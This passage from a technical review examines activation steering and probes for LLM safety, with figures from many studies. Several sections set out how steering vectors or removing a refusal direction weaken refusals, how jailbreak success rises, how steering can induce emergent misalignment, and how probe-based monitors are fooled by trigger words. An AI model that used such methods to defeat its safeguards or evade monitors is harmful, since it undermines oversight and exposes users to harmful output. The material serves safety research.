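where f is 1 if the prompt meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. To test the condition, they project the hidden state onto c and compute the cosine between the hidden state and its projection. If the cosine passes a threshold θ, the model adds v at every later step.

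In the two-number example, the condition vector is the mean difference, (3, 0). The harmful prompt (3, 1) has the projection (3, 0), and the cosine between the two is 0.95. For the other harmful prompt, (5, 3), the cosine is 0.86. The harmless prompts (1, 1) and (1, 3) have cosines of 0.71 and 0.32, so a threshold of 0.8 separates the groups. The question about the frozen computer process, (4, 6), has a cosine of 0.55 and does not trigger steering, although its mean-difference score was high enough for a false alarm. The results differ because the cosine depends only on the angle of the hidden state, not its length.

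In the real method, a search over the training data determines the layer, the threshold, and whether harmful prompts fall above or below that threshold. In the open model Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the method checks the value at layer 7 and starts steering if it is below 0.048. Lee and colleagues built their condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories, each paired with a harmless instruction. For both vectors, they used the main axis of variation in the pooled hidden states instead of the mean difference.

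"Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering" reports tests of seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. In a Qwen 1.5 chat model, conditional steering raised refusals of harmful prompts from 45.8 to 90.7 percent, but refusals of harmless prompts only from 0 to 2.2 percent. In OLMo, refusals rose from 53.1 to 86.2 percent for harmful prompts and from 5.2 to 6.0 percent for harmless ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, they rose from 19.3 to 83.3 percent for harmful prompts and from 1.0 to 2.4 percent for harmless ones. Adding the same behavior vector without a condition raised refusals of both kinds of prompt.

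The test was fairly easy for the condition vector. The harmless prompts came from the same collection as those used in training and included requests such as naming two countries that use the euro. The harmful test prompts came from the benchmark that supplied the 45 categories. Low refusal rates on these harmless prompts don't show how the method handles harmless questions that contain alarming words.

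Lee and colleagues also combined conditions into rules, using separate condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning, each built from 700 training prompts. A rule can make the model refuse when a prompt meets either of two conditions. Reversing the comparison makes it refuse everything except one topic, as an operator might want for a health assistant. This worked even for topics absent from training, such as gambling, because the rule refuses whatever doesn't resemble the permitted topic. It worked better when the permitted topic differed more in meaning from the others.

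### Several harms in one prompt

Some prompts involve more than one kind of harm. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that combines suicide and firearms. Models steered with simpler methods first offered crisis support and then gave dangerous details about the weapon. The paper's method, CAM-Steer, estimates a separate risk for each of seven harm categories and steers against all the relevant ones at once.

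For each category, CAM-Steer stores the average hidden state of safe examples and that of unsafe ones, both scaled to length 1. Call them s and u. A new prompt's hidden state, scaled in the same way, is z. The difference

m = z · u − z · s

is large when the prompt lies closer to the unsafe average. Using separate examples, Wang and colleagues convert m into a risk weight between 0 and 1, which is 0 for most safe prompts. Each category also has a safety direction, the mean difference from unsafe to safe. CAM-Steer adds these directions together in proportion to the risk weights, after removing the part of each that would only lengthen or shorten the hidden state. This gives one combined direction, d, at a right angle to z.

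Adding d to the hidden state would still change its length, so CAM-Steer rotates the state toward d:

h′ = ‖h‖ (cos θ · z + sin θ · d).

Here ‖h‖ is the original length, which stays the same. To set the angle θ, CAM-Steer averages the categories' maximum angles using the risk weights, then multiplies the result by the largest weight. Suppose two categories have maximum angles of 20 and 40 degrees. Weights of 1 and 0.5 give an average, and a rotation, of about 27 degrees. Weights of 0.2 and 0 give an average of 20 degrees but a rotation of only 4 degrees. The method makes this change once, at the last token of the prompt, and the model then writes its answer without further steering.

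CAM-Steer raised the share of harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handled safely from 72.4 to 92.7 percent, according to a GPT-4.1-mini judge, on a test of 1,400 prompts with 200 per category. Adding a mean difference came second at 87.1 percent, but it lowered the share of safe prompts with alarming words that the model handled properly to 85 percent, compared with 96 percent for CAM-Steer. Lee and colleagues' conditional method reached 69.1 percent, lower than without steering. Wang and colleagues ran that method on different data than Lee and colleagues had used, and the drop from its original results suggests that a condition tuned on one set of prompts may not suit another.

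The gains were smaller on prompts that combine several harms, which the method was designed to handle. On 628 such prompts, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 83.3 to 88.9 percent. Another method, SafeSteer, reached 87.3 percent, about ten prompts fewer, but the experimenters had supplied it with the harm categories in each prompt.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of CAM-Steer to see which ones mattered. Using a single detector and direction for all harms lowered the rate by 5.8 points in Qwen, 4.8 in Llama and 1.3 in Gemma-2-9B. Steering against only the highest-risk category lowered it less, by 0.7, 2.1 and 0.2 points respectively. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from identifying the main category, and less from combining directions. Replacing rotation with addition lowered the rate by 9.2 points in Llama, the largest drop in the comparison.

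CAM-Steer acts once, before the answer begins, while *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) checks the hidden state at every token of the answer. It uses small nonlinear classifiers trained to give positive output for safe states and negative output for unsafe ones. When the output turns negative, a formula gives the smallest change that moves the state back toward the safe side. The formula can take several classifiers into account. The method's mathematical guarantee applies only to the boundary the classifiers have learned, so if a classifier labels a harmful answer safe, the model continues unsteered.

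### Steering toward "unknown"

Besides making a model refuse harmful requests, steering can be used to make it reply "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on 4,000 questions from PopQA, a collection of factual questions with short answers. They allowed the models to give that reply and collected six answers per question: the model's most likely answer and five random samples.

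They called an error uncertain if none of the six answers was correct and the model repeated its main answer in at most two of the five samples. They called an error confident if the model repeated the wrong answer in at least four. The steering direction was the mean difference between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one. To avoid steering a question with a direction computed from it, they split the questions in half and steered each half with a direction computed from the other. The table shows how much the share of "I don't know" answers rose, in percentage points.

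| Questions and push | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, "unknown" direction | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors, "unknown" direction | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers, "unknown" direction | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The random direction had the same side effect on neutral text, so most of the increase on uncertain errors comes from the "unknown" direction itself. The contrast between uncertain and confident errors is harder to interpret, because when Sadeghi and Becker steered more strongly along the random direction, uncertain errors again changed far more often than confident ones. A model's uncertain answers seem to be easy to change in general, and the "unknown" direction changes them with less disturbance.

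The direction may also reflect abstention more than ignorance. Without steering, the models already declined to answer 57 to 78 percent of the questions. These abstentions made up 68 to 92 percent of the examples on the "unknown" side of the contrast, so the direction mainly separates questions that a model declines from questions that it gets right. Confident errors are more dangerous for users than abstentions, but steering changed few of them. In LLaMA, it turned a larger share of correct answers than of confident errors into "I don't know".

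Steering did not help the models recall facts either. On some questions that a model got wrong, at least one of its five samples had been correct, so it was able to produce the right answer. Steering corrected 11 percent of these errors in LLaMA and 3 percent in each of the other models, while the random direction corrected 6, 6 and 9 percent. The groups were small, with 71, 33 and 35 questions.

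As in conditional steering, a probe can be used to apply the push only to questions that seem to need it. In LLaMA, this cut the loss of correct answers from 7 points to 2 but kept only 65 percent of the gain on uncertain errors. In Qwen, the loss fell from 3 points to 0.8, and 84 percent of the gain remained. Gemma had little loss to prevent. Sadeghi and Becker had required in advance that the probe keep at least 80 percent of the gain and at least halve the loss of correct answers, and it met that standard only in Qwen. A simpler way of selecting questions, based on how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens, met the standard only in LLaMA.

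### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

An operator who wants different answers can also ask for them in the prompt or train the model further. Wu and colleagues designed AxBench to compare these options. They used two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. Steering methods learned each concept from 144 examples, half of which contained it. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's request. The table gives averages over both models, including how well the methods detected the concept in a text, where Wu and colleagues tested this.

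| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning through trained edits to hidden states) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small additions to the weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe used for steering | 0.098 | 0.940 |

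Prompting steered best. The mean difference and the linear probe tied for best at detecting concepts, but the mean difference steered far worse than prompting, and the probe barely steered at all. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best directions for detecting and steering differ. Prompting scored about 0.71 in the smaller model and 1.07 in the larger one, while the mean difference scored 0.24 in both.

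Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders. When they used labeled examples to select and label the dictionary entries, steering came close to LoRA's score.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, studied why prompting works better. They ran the same answer through a model with and without an instruction in the prompt and subtracted the hidden states. The difference at each token is the push that the instruction gives. With an instruction to flatter the user, this push was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally everywhere. They therefore trained a steering method to imitate the prompt. It calculates the strength at each token from the hidden state there:

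h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v.

The learned vector v gives the steering direction, and the learned parameters w and b set the steering strength. When applied at every layer, the method scored 1.120 in Gemma-2-9B, where prompting scored 1.075, and 0.871 in Gemma-2-2B, where prompting scored 0.731. In the smaller model, the answers became noticeably less relevant to the question. Heyman and Vandeputte took the prompting scores from the original AxBench paper.

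On instructions about format, such as dividing a reply into sections, the best steering method did better than prompting in two of four models and worse in the other two. Combining steering with prompting gave the best results in all four. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7 percent of the instructions with prompting alone and 93.1 percent with both. The combination made the text less coherent in most of the models.

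Xenos and colleagues' filtered direction needs no such training. Prompting still scored higher than steering on AxBench, with 0.97 to 0.78 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.03 to 0.84 in Gemma-2-9B, but steering scored higher on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models they tested. Gemma's truthfulness score, out of 100, was 79.5 without intervention, 71.9 with prompting and 92.2 with steering. The comparison wasn't quite even, because they tuned the steering separately for each concept but used a short standard instruction for prompting.

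Steering with the filtered direction may also weaken less than an instruction over a long conversation. Over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept fell from 93 to 80 percent with the filtered direction, and from 91 to 71 percent with an instruction at the start. With the mean difference, the share fell from 36 to 10 percent as the model began repeating itself. This test covered only five concepts.

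Most of these comparisons concern topics, styles and personality. For refusals, Lee and colleagues found that in most categories, conditional steering kept models to one permitted topic better than an instruction did. The tests also used models with at most 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the strongest current ones. If prompting keeps improving with model size, as it did in AxBench, the tests may underestimate how well it works in larger models.

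### What steered answers are evidence of

A steering experiment with a matched random control can show a causal effect in one model, on prompts like those in the test. It doesn't show that the model normally produces the behavior in the same way. For example, Heyman and Vandeputte found that an instruction and a constant vector can both make a model flatter the user, but they change its hidden states in different patterns.

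The results after steering also do not show which model is safer. Of the three models in Lee and colleagues' main results, OLMo refused the largest share of harmful prompts before steering (53.1 percent), followed by Qwen (45.8) and Hermes 2 Pro (19.3). After steering, Qwen refused the most (90.7 percent), followed by OLMo (86.2) and Hermes 2 Pro (83.3), and the gap between the highest and lowest rates shrank from 34 points to 7. The steered rates also depend on each model's vectors, threshold and strength, so only the unsteered rates describe the model that someone would download.

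## Experiments on when steering fails and what else it changes

Most steering results are averages over a set of prompts. An average can look good even if the vector does nothing on some prompts and has the opposite of the intended effect on others. Suppose a researcher wants a model to answer "Yes" and measures how much steering changes the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No". This difference rises by 4 on six of ten prompts, stays the same on one, and falls by 2 on three. The average effect is +1.8, although the vector failed or backfired on four of the ten prompts.

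### Prompts on which steering backfires

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, examined individual prompts as well as averages. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behavior, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each behavior they computed a mean difference in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. They steered each prompt at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the gap between the two answers' scores. The slope is called the steerability, and a negative slope means that steering moves the model away from the intended answer. Slopes varied widely between prompts for every behavior, and for several behaviors almost half of the prompts had negative slopes.

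Part of this variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that "A" and "B", or "Yes" and "No", each marked the target behavior equally often. The models were still easier to steer toward one letter or word than the other, and which one was easier depended on the behavior.

They also tested vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. The vectors carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This limits the usefulness of the vectors, because people mostly want steering for behavior that a model doesn't already show.

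### Two measurements that predict failure

Behaviors that were hard to steer in one of the two models tended to be hard to steer in the other. Braun looked for the reason in the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 of the question sets. Braun computed each vector from 250 questions, pairing every question once with the answer that shows the behavior and once with the other answer. On 500 new questions per behavior, steering moved the answer scores the wrong way about a third of the time, ranging from 3 to 50 percent across behaviors.

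Steering is more likely to fail when the individual pairs agree less. Each pair gives a difference dᵢ between two hidden states, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences. Agreement is the average cosine between dᵢ and v. Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.6 with it. Both differences have length 5, but the vector has length 3 because the 4 and −4 cancel. In Braun's data, individual differences were about twice as long as the vector for the easiest behaviors to steer and more than four times as long for the hardest.

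The other predictor is how well the two groups of hidden states separate along the vector. Braun measures it as

d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2),

where m₁ and m₀ are the groups' average positions along the vector and s₁ and s₀ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4. For bell-shaped groups, only about 2 percent of each then lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and the share is 31 percent.

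Higher agreement and better separation both went with larger average effects and fewer backfires, and the rank correlations were statistically significant. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found similar relationships in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, which tested six newer models on 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. They defined separation as the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the groups. Depending on the model, steerability had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with separation and 0.63 to 0.82 with agreement. Across all models, the correlation between separation and steerability was still 0.74 after they controlled for the dataset, and also after they controlled for the layer. Separation can therefore help researchers choose a layer and judge whether a behavior is worth steering.

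To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial hidden states in which they knew the true direction of a concept. Greater separation went with a closer match between the mean difference and that direction (rank correlation 0.91). Poor separation may therefore mean that the vector points the wrong way, although Bhattarai and Alhanai assumed a single true direction when they built the data.

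These measurements predict which behaviors are hard to steer, but not on which prompts steering will backfire. Braun computed vectors for the same behaviors from seven kinds of training prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with average cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. No kind was clearly better, and each kind backfired on 29 to 43 percent of test questions. Behaviors that were easy to steer with one kind were usually easy to steer with the others. The correlations between kinds were much weaker on individual questions, and sometimes negative, so two vectors with similar average effects can fail on different prompts.

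Adding instructions to the training prompts also made the pairs agree more without making steering more reliable. This suggests that agreement results from a behavior being easy to steer, and that raising it artificially doesn't help. More data wouldn't help much either. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same experiments, found that vectors computed from different samples of 200 or more examples were almost identical.

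Some behaviors may need more than one direction. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang and Miehling (2026) used a single direction to control refusals that come from safety training, and several different directions worked about equally well. Even combinations of five directions did not reliably control refusals in general contexts. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that many refusals unrelated to safety persist after the safety direction is removed.

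### When the model reasons in writing first

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text can make steering less effective. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B 100 harmful requests, all of which it refused without steering. They then steered it away from refusal along a mean-difference direction and varied how they handled the written reasoning.

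| Written reasoning | Steering during the answer | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, kept fixed | no | 0% |
| Original, kept fixed | yes | 39% |
| Left out | yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | no | 48% |

The 39 percent was the best result at any layer when the model kept the reasoning it wrote without steering and steering affected only the final answer. A direction measured at the end of the reasoning instead of the end of the instruction reached 43 percent, but that difference is too small to interpret because the automatic judge matched human labels on only 86 percent of a sample of 50 answers.

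When the model also wrote its reasoning under steering, as it would in ordinary use, 94 percent of refusals disappeared, so the low figure doesn't mean that steering is weak in reasoning models generally. Steering away from refusal is less effective when the reasoning already on the page supports refusing, and more effective when that reasoning was itself written under steering. The last row shows that some of the effect remains after steering is switched off, because the model continues from the text it has already written. Yang and colleagues tested only one model and only steered it away from refusal, so their results don't show whether reasoning can also weaken steering toward refusal.

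### Vectors that weaken refusal by accident

A steering vector for one behavior can also change another behavior. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered models toward or away from various behaviors and measured how often jailbreaks then produced harmful answers. Depending on the behavior, the jailbreak success rate rose by up to 57 percent or fell by up to 50 percent. They attribute this to overlap between the steering vectors and the directions for refusal.

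Even steering for a harmless output format can have this effect. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that a vector for producing JSON raised the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 20 to 26 percent. The test had 50 questions, so the increase was three questions. A vector for general compliance raised the rate to 34 percent.

If the harm came only from overlap with the known refusal direction, removing that component from the vector would fix it. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, compared this simple fix with one of their own. They train a direction r of length 1 and remove the vector's component along it:

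v* = v − (r · v) r,

then restore the vector's original length. Training chooses r so that the steered model refuses harmful prompts at least as often as the unsteered one. It also has to keep most of the intended effect and avoid extra refusals of harmless prompts. The table gives average jailbreak success rates for vectors that target three behaviors: accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness.

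| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Trained direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the known refusal direction helped little in two of the three models, so overlap with that direction is only part of the explanation. Results in some individual tests were also much worse than the averages. Llama's highest rate in any one test was 4.7 percent without steering, 51.2 percent with it, and 8.3 percent after the trained fix. In Qwen2.5-7B, the corrected vector made the model safer than it was without steering, so the fix must do more there than remove a harmful component. The corrected vector itself strengthens refusal, which the training objective rewards.

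### Steering against needless refusals

Some models refuse harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. An operator might steer against these refusals and check that the model still refuses harmful requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé found that this check is not enough. They tested five steering methods in four models, using training data that also included refusals of harmful requests. They then put 25 known jailbreaks in front of each of 100 harmful requests. The table shows the results for the mean difference, before and after steering.

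| Model | Alarming but harmless requests answered | Safe responses to harmful requests | Safe responses to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

The first model lost 4 points on the ordinary safety check and 28 on the jailbreak test. All 20 combinations of method and model lost safety under jailbreaks, by 5 to 30 points. Fluency and scores on general knowledge and mathematics mostly stayed the same, so those tests would not have revealed the problem either.

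Goyal and Daumé explain the gap with a plot of hidden states from Qwen. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lie much closer to harmless requests than harmful requests without one do. So a vector that makes the model more willing to answer prompts in that region also makes it more willing to answer jailbroken harmful requests.

### Harm that spreads beyond one subject

A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a steering vector can have the same effect without changing the weights. They derived a vector from the difference between Qwen3.5-27B and a copy trained on insecure code, then used it to steer the original model.

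The steered model gave answers that were both harmful and coherent in all 16 categories of request tested, including fraud, malware and disinformation, while the unsteered model gave almost none. Overall, the steered model gave such answers more often than the copy trained on insecure code. Vectors derived from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rate. The effect appeared in several model families, but its size depended heavily on the model and the layer.

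Unlike the JSON vector, these vectors came from deliberately harmful training, so they don't show that ordinary steering would spread harm in this way. The test prompts were themselves harmful requests, so some of the effect may be a general loss of refusal rather than a new tendency to cause harm unprompted. Cao and colleagues note that earlier experiments with random vectors and sparse-autoencoder directions also weakened refusal, but the effects carried over poorly between subjects.

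### Languages within one model

A refusal direction measured in one language can work in another. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a direction from any language in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests worked in all 14 languages they tested. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the experiment to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, which have much less text available for training. For each language, Ivanova measured a refusal direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, removed it, and recorded how often the model complied with harmful requests in the other languages.

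| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Transfer is asymmetric. Removing the English direction eliminates most of the few refusals in Bashkir, but removing the Bashkir direction barely changes English. The high figures for Bashkir and Tajik are misleading on their own, because the model complied with most requests in those languages from the start. Ivanova therefore calculates the share of remaining refusals that disappears:

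Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (100% − compliance before).

Removing the English direction eliminates 81 percent of the remaining refusals in Bashkir, while removing the Belarusian direction eliminates only 13 percent. Removing the Bashkir direction instead raises refusals in Bashkir from 12 to 28 percent.

The Tajik direction had no effect on refusal in Tajik itself, but by the same formula it removed 63 percent of refusals in Belarusian and 30 percent in English. Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably change refusal in any of the languages is therefore too strong for Tajik. A likely reason for the overall pattern is that when a model seldom refuses in a language, there is little refusal to measure. Harmful and harmless prompts were also poorly separated in Bashkir and Tajik at the layer used. The Bashkir direction was nearly at a right angle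 to the English one at that layer and resembled it more at later layers, so using a different layer might change the results.

The opposite test, adding the English direction, matters more to an operator who wants to add refusals. It cut compliance with harmful requests from 24 to 1 percent in Belarusian, but only from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. The prompts were machine translations, and the people who checked them relied on Russian, Turkish and Farsi. If some requests lost their harmful meaning in translation, the compliance rates for these languages are too high.

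### How far the countermeasures help

Using a detector to decide when to steer, as conditional steering and Sadeghi and Becker's probe do, can limit the damage to ordinary requests. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) applies the idea to each token, allowing a larger change where the hidden state already lies strongly along the steering direction and a smaller one where it doesn't. But this approach depends on the detector's accuracy. If jailbroken requests look harmless in the hidden states, as in Goyal and Daumé's plot, a detector that reads those states may allow steering on prompts that should not be steered.

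Limiting the steering strength reduces side effects but doesn't remove their cause. Goyal and Daumé chose strengths that best balanced answering harmless requests with refusing harmful ones, and the models still became easier to jailbreak. A weaker push also doesn't prevent backfires, because a vector that points the wrong way for a prompt still does so at half the strength. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, harmful answers increased with strength at first and declined only when the text began to break down, so testing only at high strength could underestimate the danger.

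Norm-preserving methods, such as CAM-Steer, rotate the hidden state without changing its length. *Angular Steering* (2025) confines the rotation to a plane, which leaves all directions perpendicular to that plane unchanged and should disturb other concepts less. The evidence for preserving length is mixed. In *Selective Steering* (2026), a version that strictly preserved length changed refusals far more often in three models than one that didn't. That test measured how well steering overcomes refusal, so it is evidence of stronger control, not of greater safety. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares six methods in seven models and finds that concepts lie mainly in the direction of the hidden state, which supports rotation. But at high strengths, strictly preserving length made the text much less predictable and reduced the models' abilities.

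Robustness tests reveal problems that other checks miss, but they don't change the vector. Such tests have been rare. Of 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, two checked for changes in closely related behavior, and none repeated that check under jailbreaks. Developers can also use jailbreaks to improve a vector, though the improved vector may fail against new jailbreaks. Li and Kasneci trained their correction with three fixed jailbreak templates, and it also reduced the success of three automated attacks that weren't used in training. This is the best evidence here that a correction can carry over to new prompts.

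### What a good result says about the next prompt

A success rate on a test set estimates the chance of success on another prompt drawn from the same source. If steering backfired on a third of the test questions, it has about a one-in-three chance of backfiring on the next question of that kind. Even if steering works on all of 100 randomly chosen prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a service that steers a million answers would have 30,000 failures.

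The estimate doesn't cover prompts from a different source. After steering, Llama-3.1-8B responded safely to 93 percent of plain harmful requests, but to only 27 percent of those preceded by a jailbreak. The first figure alone gives no basis for predicting the second. The same applies to a new language or to a model that writes out its reasoning. Operators can test each of these cases to extend what their results cover, but they can't test jailbreaks that nobody has written yet.

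## Experiments on classifying the risk of single prompts

A probe reads hidden states that the model computes anyway and does not change the answer, so it has none of steering's side effects. It can still miss harmful prompts and flag harmless ones. Researchers have tried increasingly complex designs to reduce both errors, but the measured error rates depend more on the test prompts than on the design.

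### Probe designs and their costs

The simplest probe reads one token. It adds a constant b to the score w · h, with learned weights w, and turns the result into a probability with the sigmoid function σ:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

In Llama-3.1-8B, the dot product takes 4,096 multiplications. The model itself does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token it reads, which is about two million times as many. The probe adds this little computation only for an operator who runs the model anyway and has access to its hidden states.

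Other probes pool, which means that they combine information from all the tokens. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared reading the last token with five kinds of pooling. A mean probe averages the tokens' scores, and a maximum probe takes the highest. A rolling-mean probe averages over stretches of 40 tokens and takes the highest average. A softmax probe computes a weighted average in which high-scoring tokens count for more. An attention probe learns the weights separately, using a second vector q:

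s = Σₜ aₜ (v · hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σᵢ exp(q · hᵢ).

Here v scores how risky each token looks, and q sets how much that token counts. This takes two dot products per token, which is still very little computation.

Suppose a harmless prompt of ten tokens contains one alarming word that scores 8, while the other tokens score 0. In a harmful prompt of the same length, every token scores 3. The averages are 0.8 and 3, so a mean probe correctly ranks the harmful prompt higher. A maximum probe compares 8 with 3 and gets the order wrong. But a mean probe can miss a short harmful passage in a long text. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token document score 8 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.08.

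He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trace many false alarms to softmax and maximum pooling, which let a few words determine the score. Biologists and chemists use many of the same terms as people who want to build weapons. Their probe averages token scores over windows of 16 tokens and trains on the mean of the eight highest averages. One token with a very high score can still raise all eight averages because neighboring windows overlap, but the training also penalizes uneven scores on harmless conversations.

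No pooling method is best everywhere. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, attention, softmax and mean probes did best, and the last-token probe was consistently poor. But *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that in OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaging over tokens was much worse than reading the last one. The results may conflict because the tasks differed. Any part of a conversation can make it high-stakes, while a model may represent the overall sentiment of a movie review at the last token.

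A small neural network can replace the single dot product with a few hundred and combine them in a nonlinear way. Polynomial classifiers also allow for interactions between entries of the hidden state, but they do the extra work only when a prompt is hard to classify. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe on the average hidden state z and add up to four further terms:

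s = b + w · z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · z)ᵏ, with k from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64.

The numbers λ and the vectors u are learned. As an invented example of what the extra terms can do, suppose the hidden states (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are harmful and (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are harmless. No straight line separates the two groups, but the product of a state's two coordinates is −1 for the harmful states and 1 for the harmless ones. The squared term can compute this product, because z₁z₂ = ¼(z₁ + z₂)² − ¼(z₁ − z₂)².

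Each added term needs 64 dot products, so the classifier stops as soon as its estimated probability of harm falls below a limit τ or rises above 1 − τ. With τ at 0.1, a prompt with a probability of 0.03 needs only the linear probe, while one with 0.4 goes on to the squared term. To make early stopping work, Oldfield and colleagues train the terms one after another and freeze the earlier ones. With suitable limits, early stopping performed about as well as the full polynomial and used only slightly more computation than a linear probe.

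On the test prompts of WildGuardMix, a large safety dataset, the full polynomial's F1 score was only 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe's in four models. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. All the probes had scored between 95 and 98 on prompts held back from the training data but scored only 83 to 89 on the separate test set, a drop much larger than the polynomial's gain.

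### Probes against language-model monitors

An operator can also have a second language model read and judge each prompt. To compare this method with probing, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B to recognize "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on texts written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, which included medical notes, conversations about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

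The best probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91, comparable to monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, with about a millionth of the computation. Larger models prompted to judge the texts did better than the probes. The test was somewhat easier than real use, because GPT-4o also supplied the labels and McKenzie and colleagues dropped texts whose stakes it rated as intermediate or uncertain. Adding as few as 32 examples from a test source to the training data improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

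Probes and language-model monitors also made different mistakes, so combining them helped. McKenzie and colleagues used a monitor to score the texts whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. This combination did as well with a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scoring 40 percent of the texts as that monitor did alone when scoring all of them.

Prompts written to confuse the attention probe revealed some crude errors. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people got a lower score when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

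### Trigger words and sentence patterns

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that such errors are typical. They trained probes on the last token's hidden state in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones came from one of two collections of such prompts. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new prompts from the same collections.

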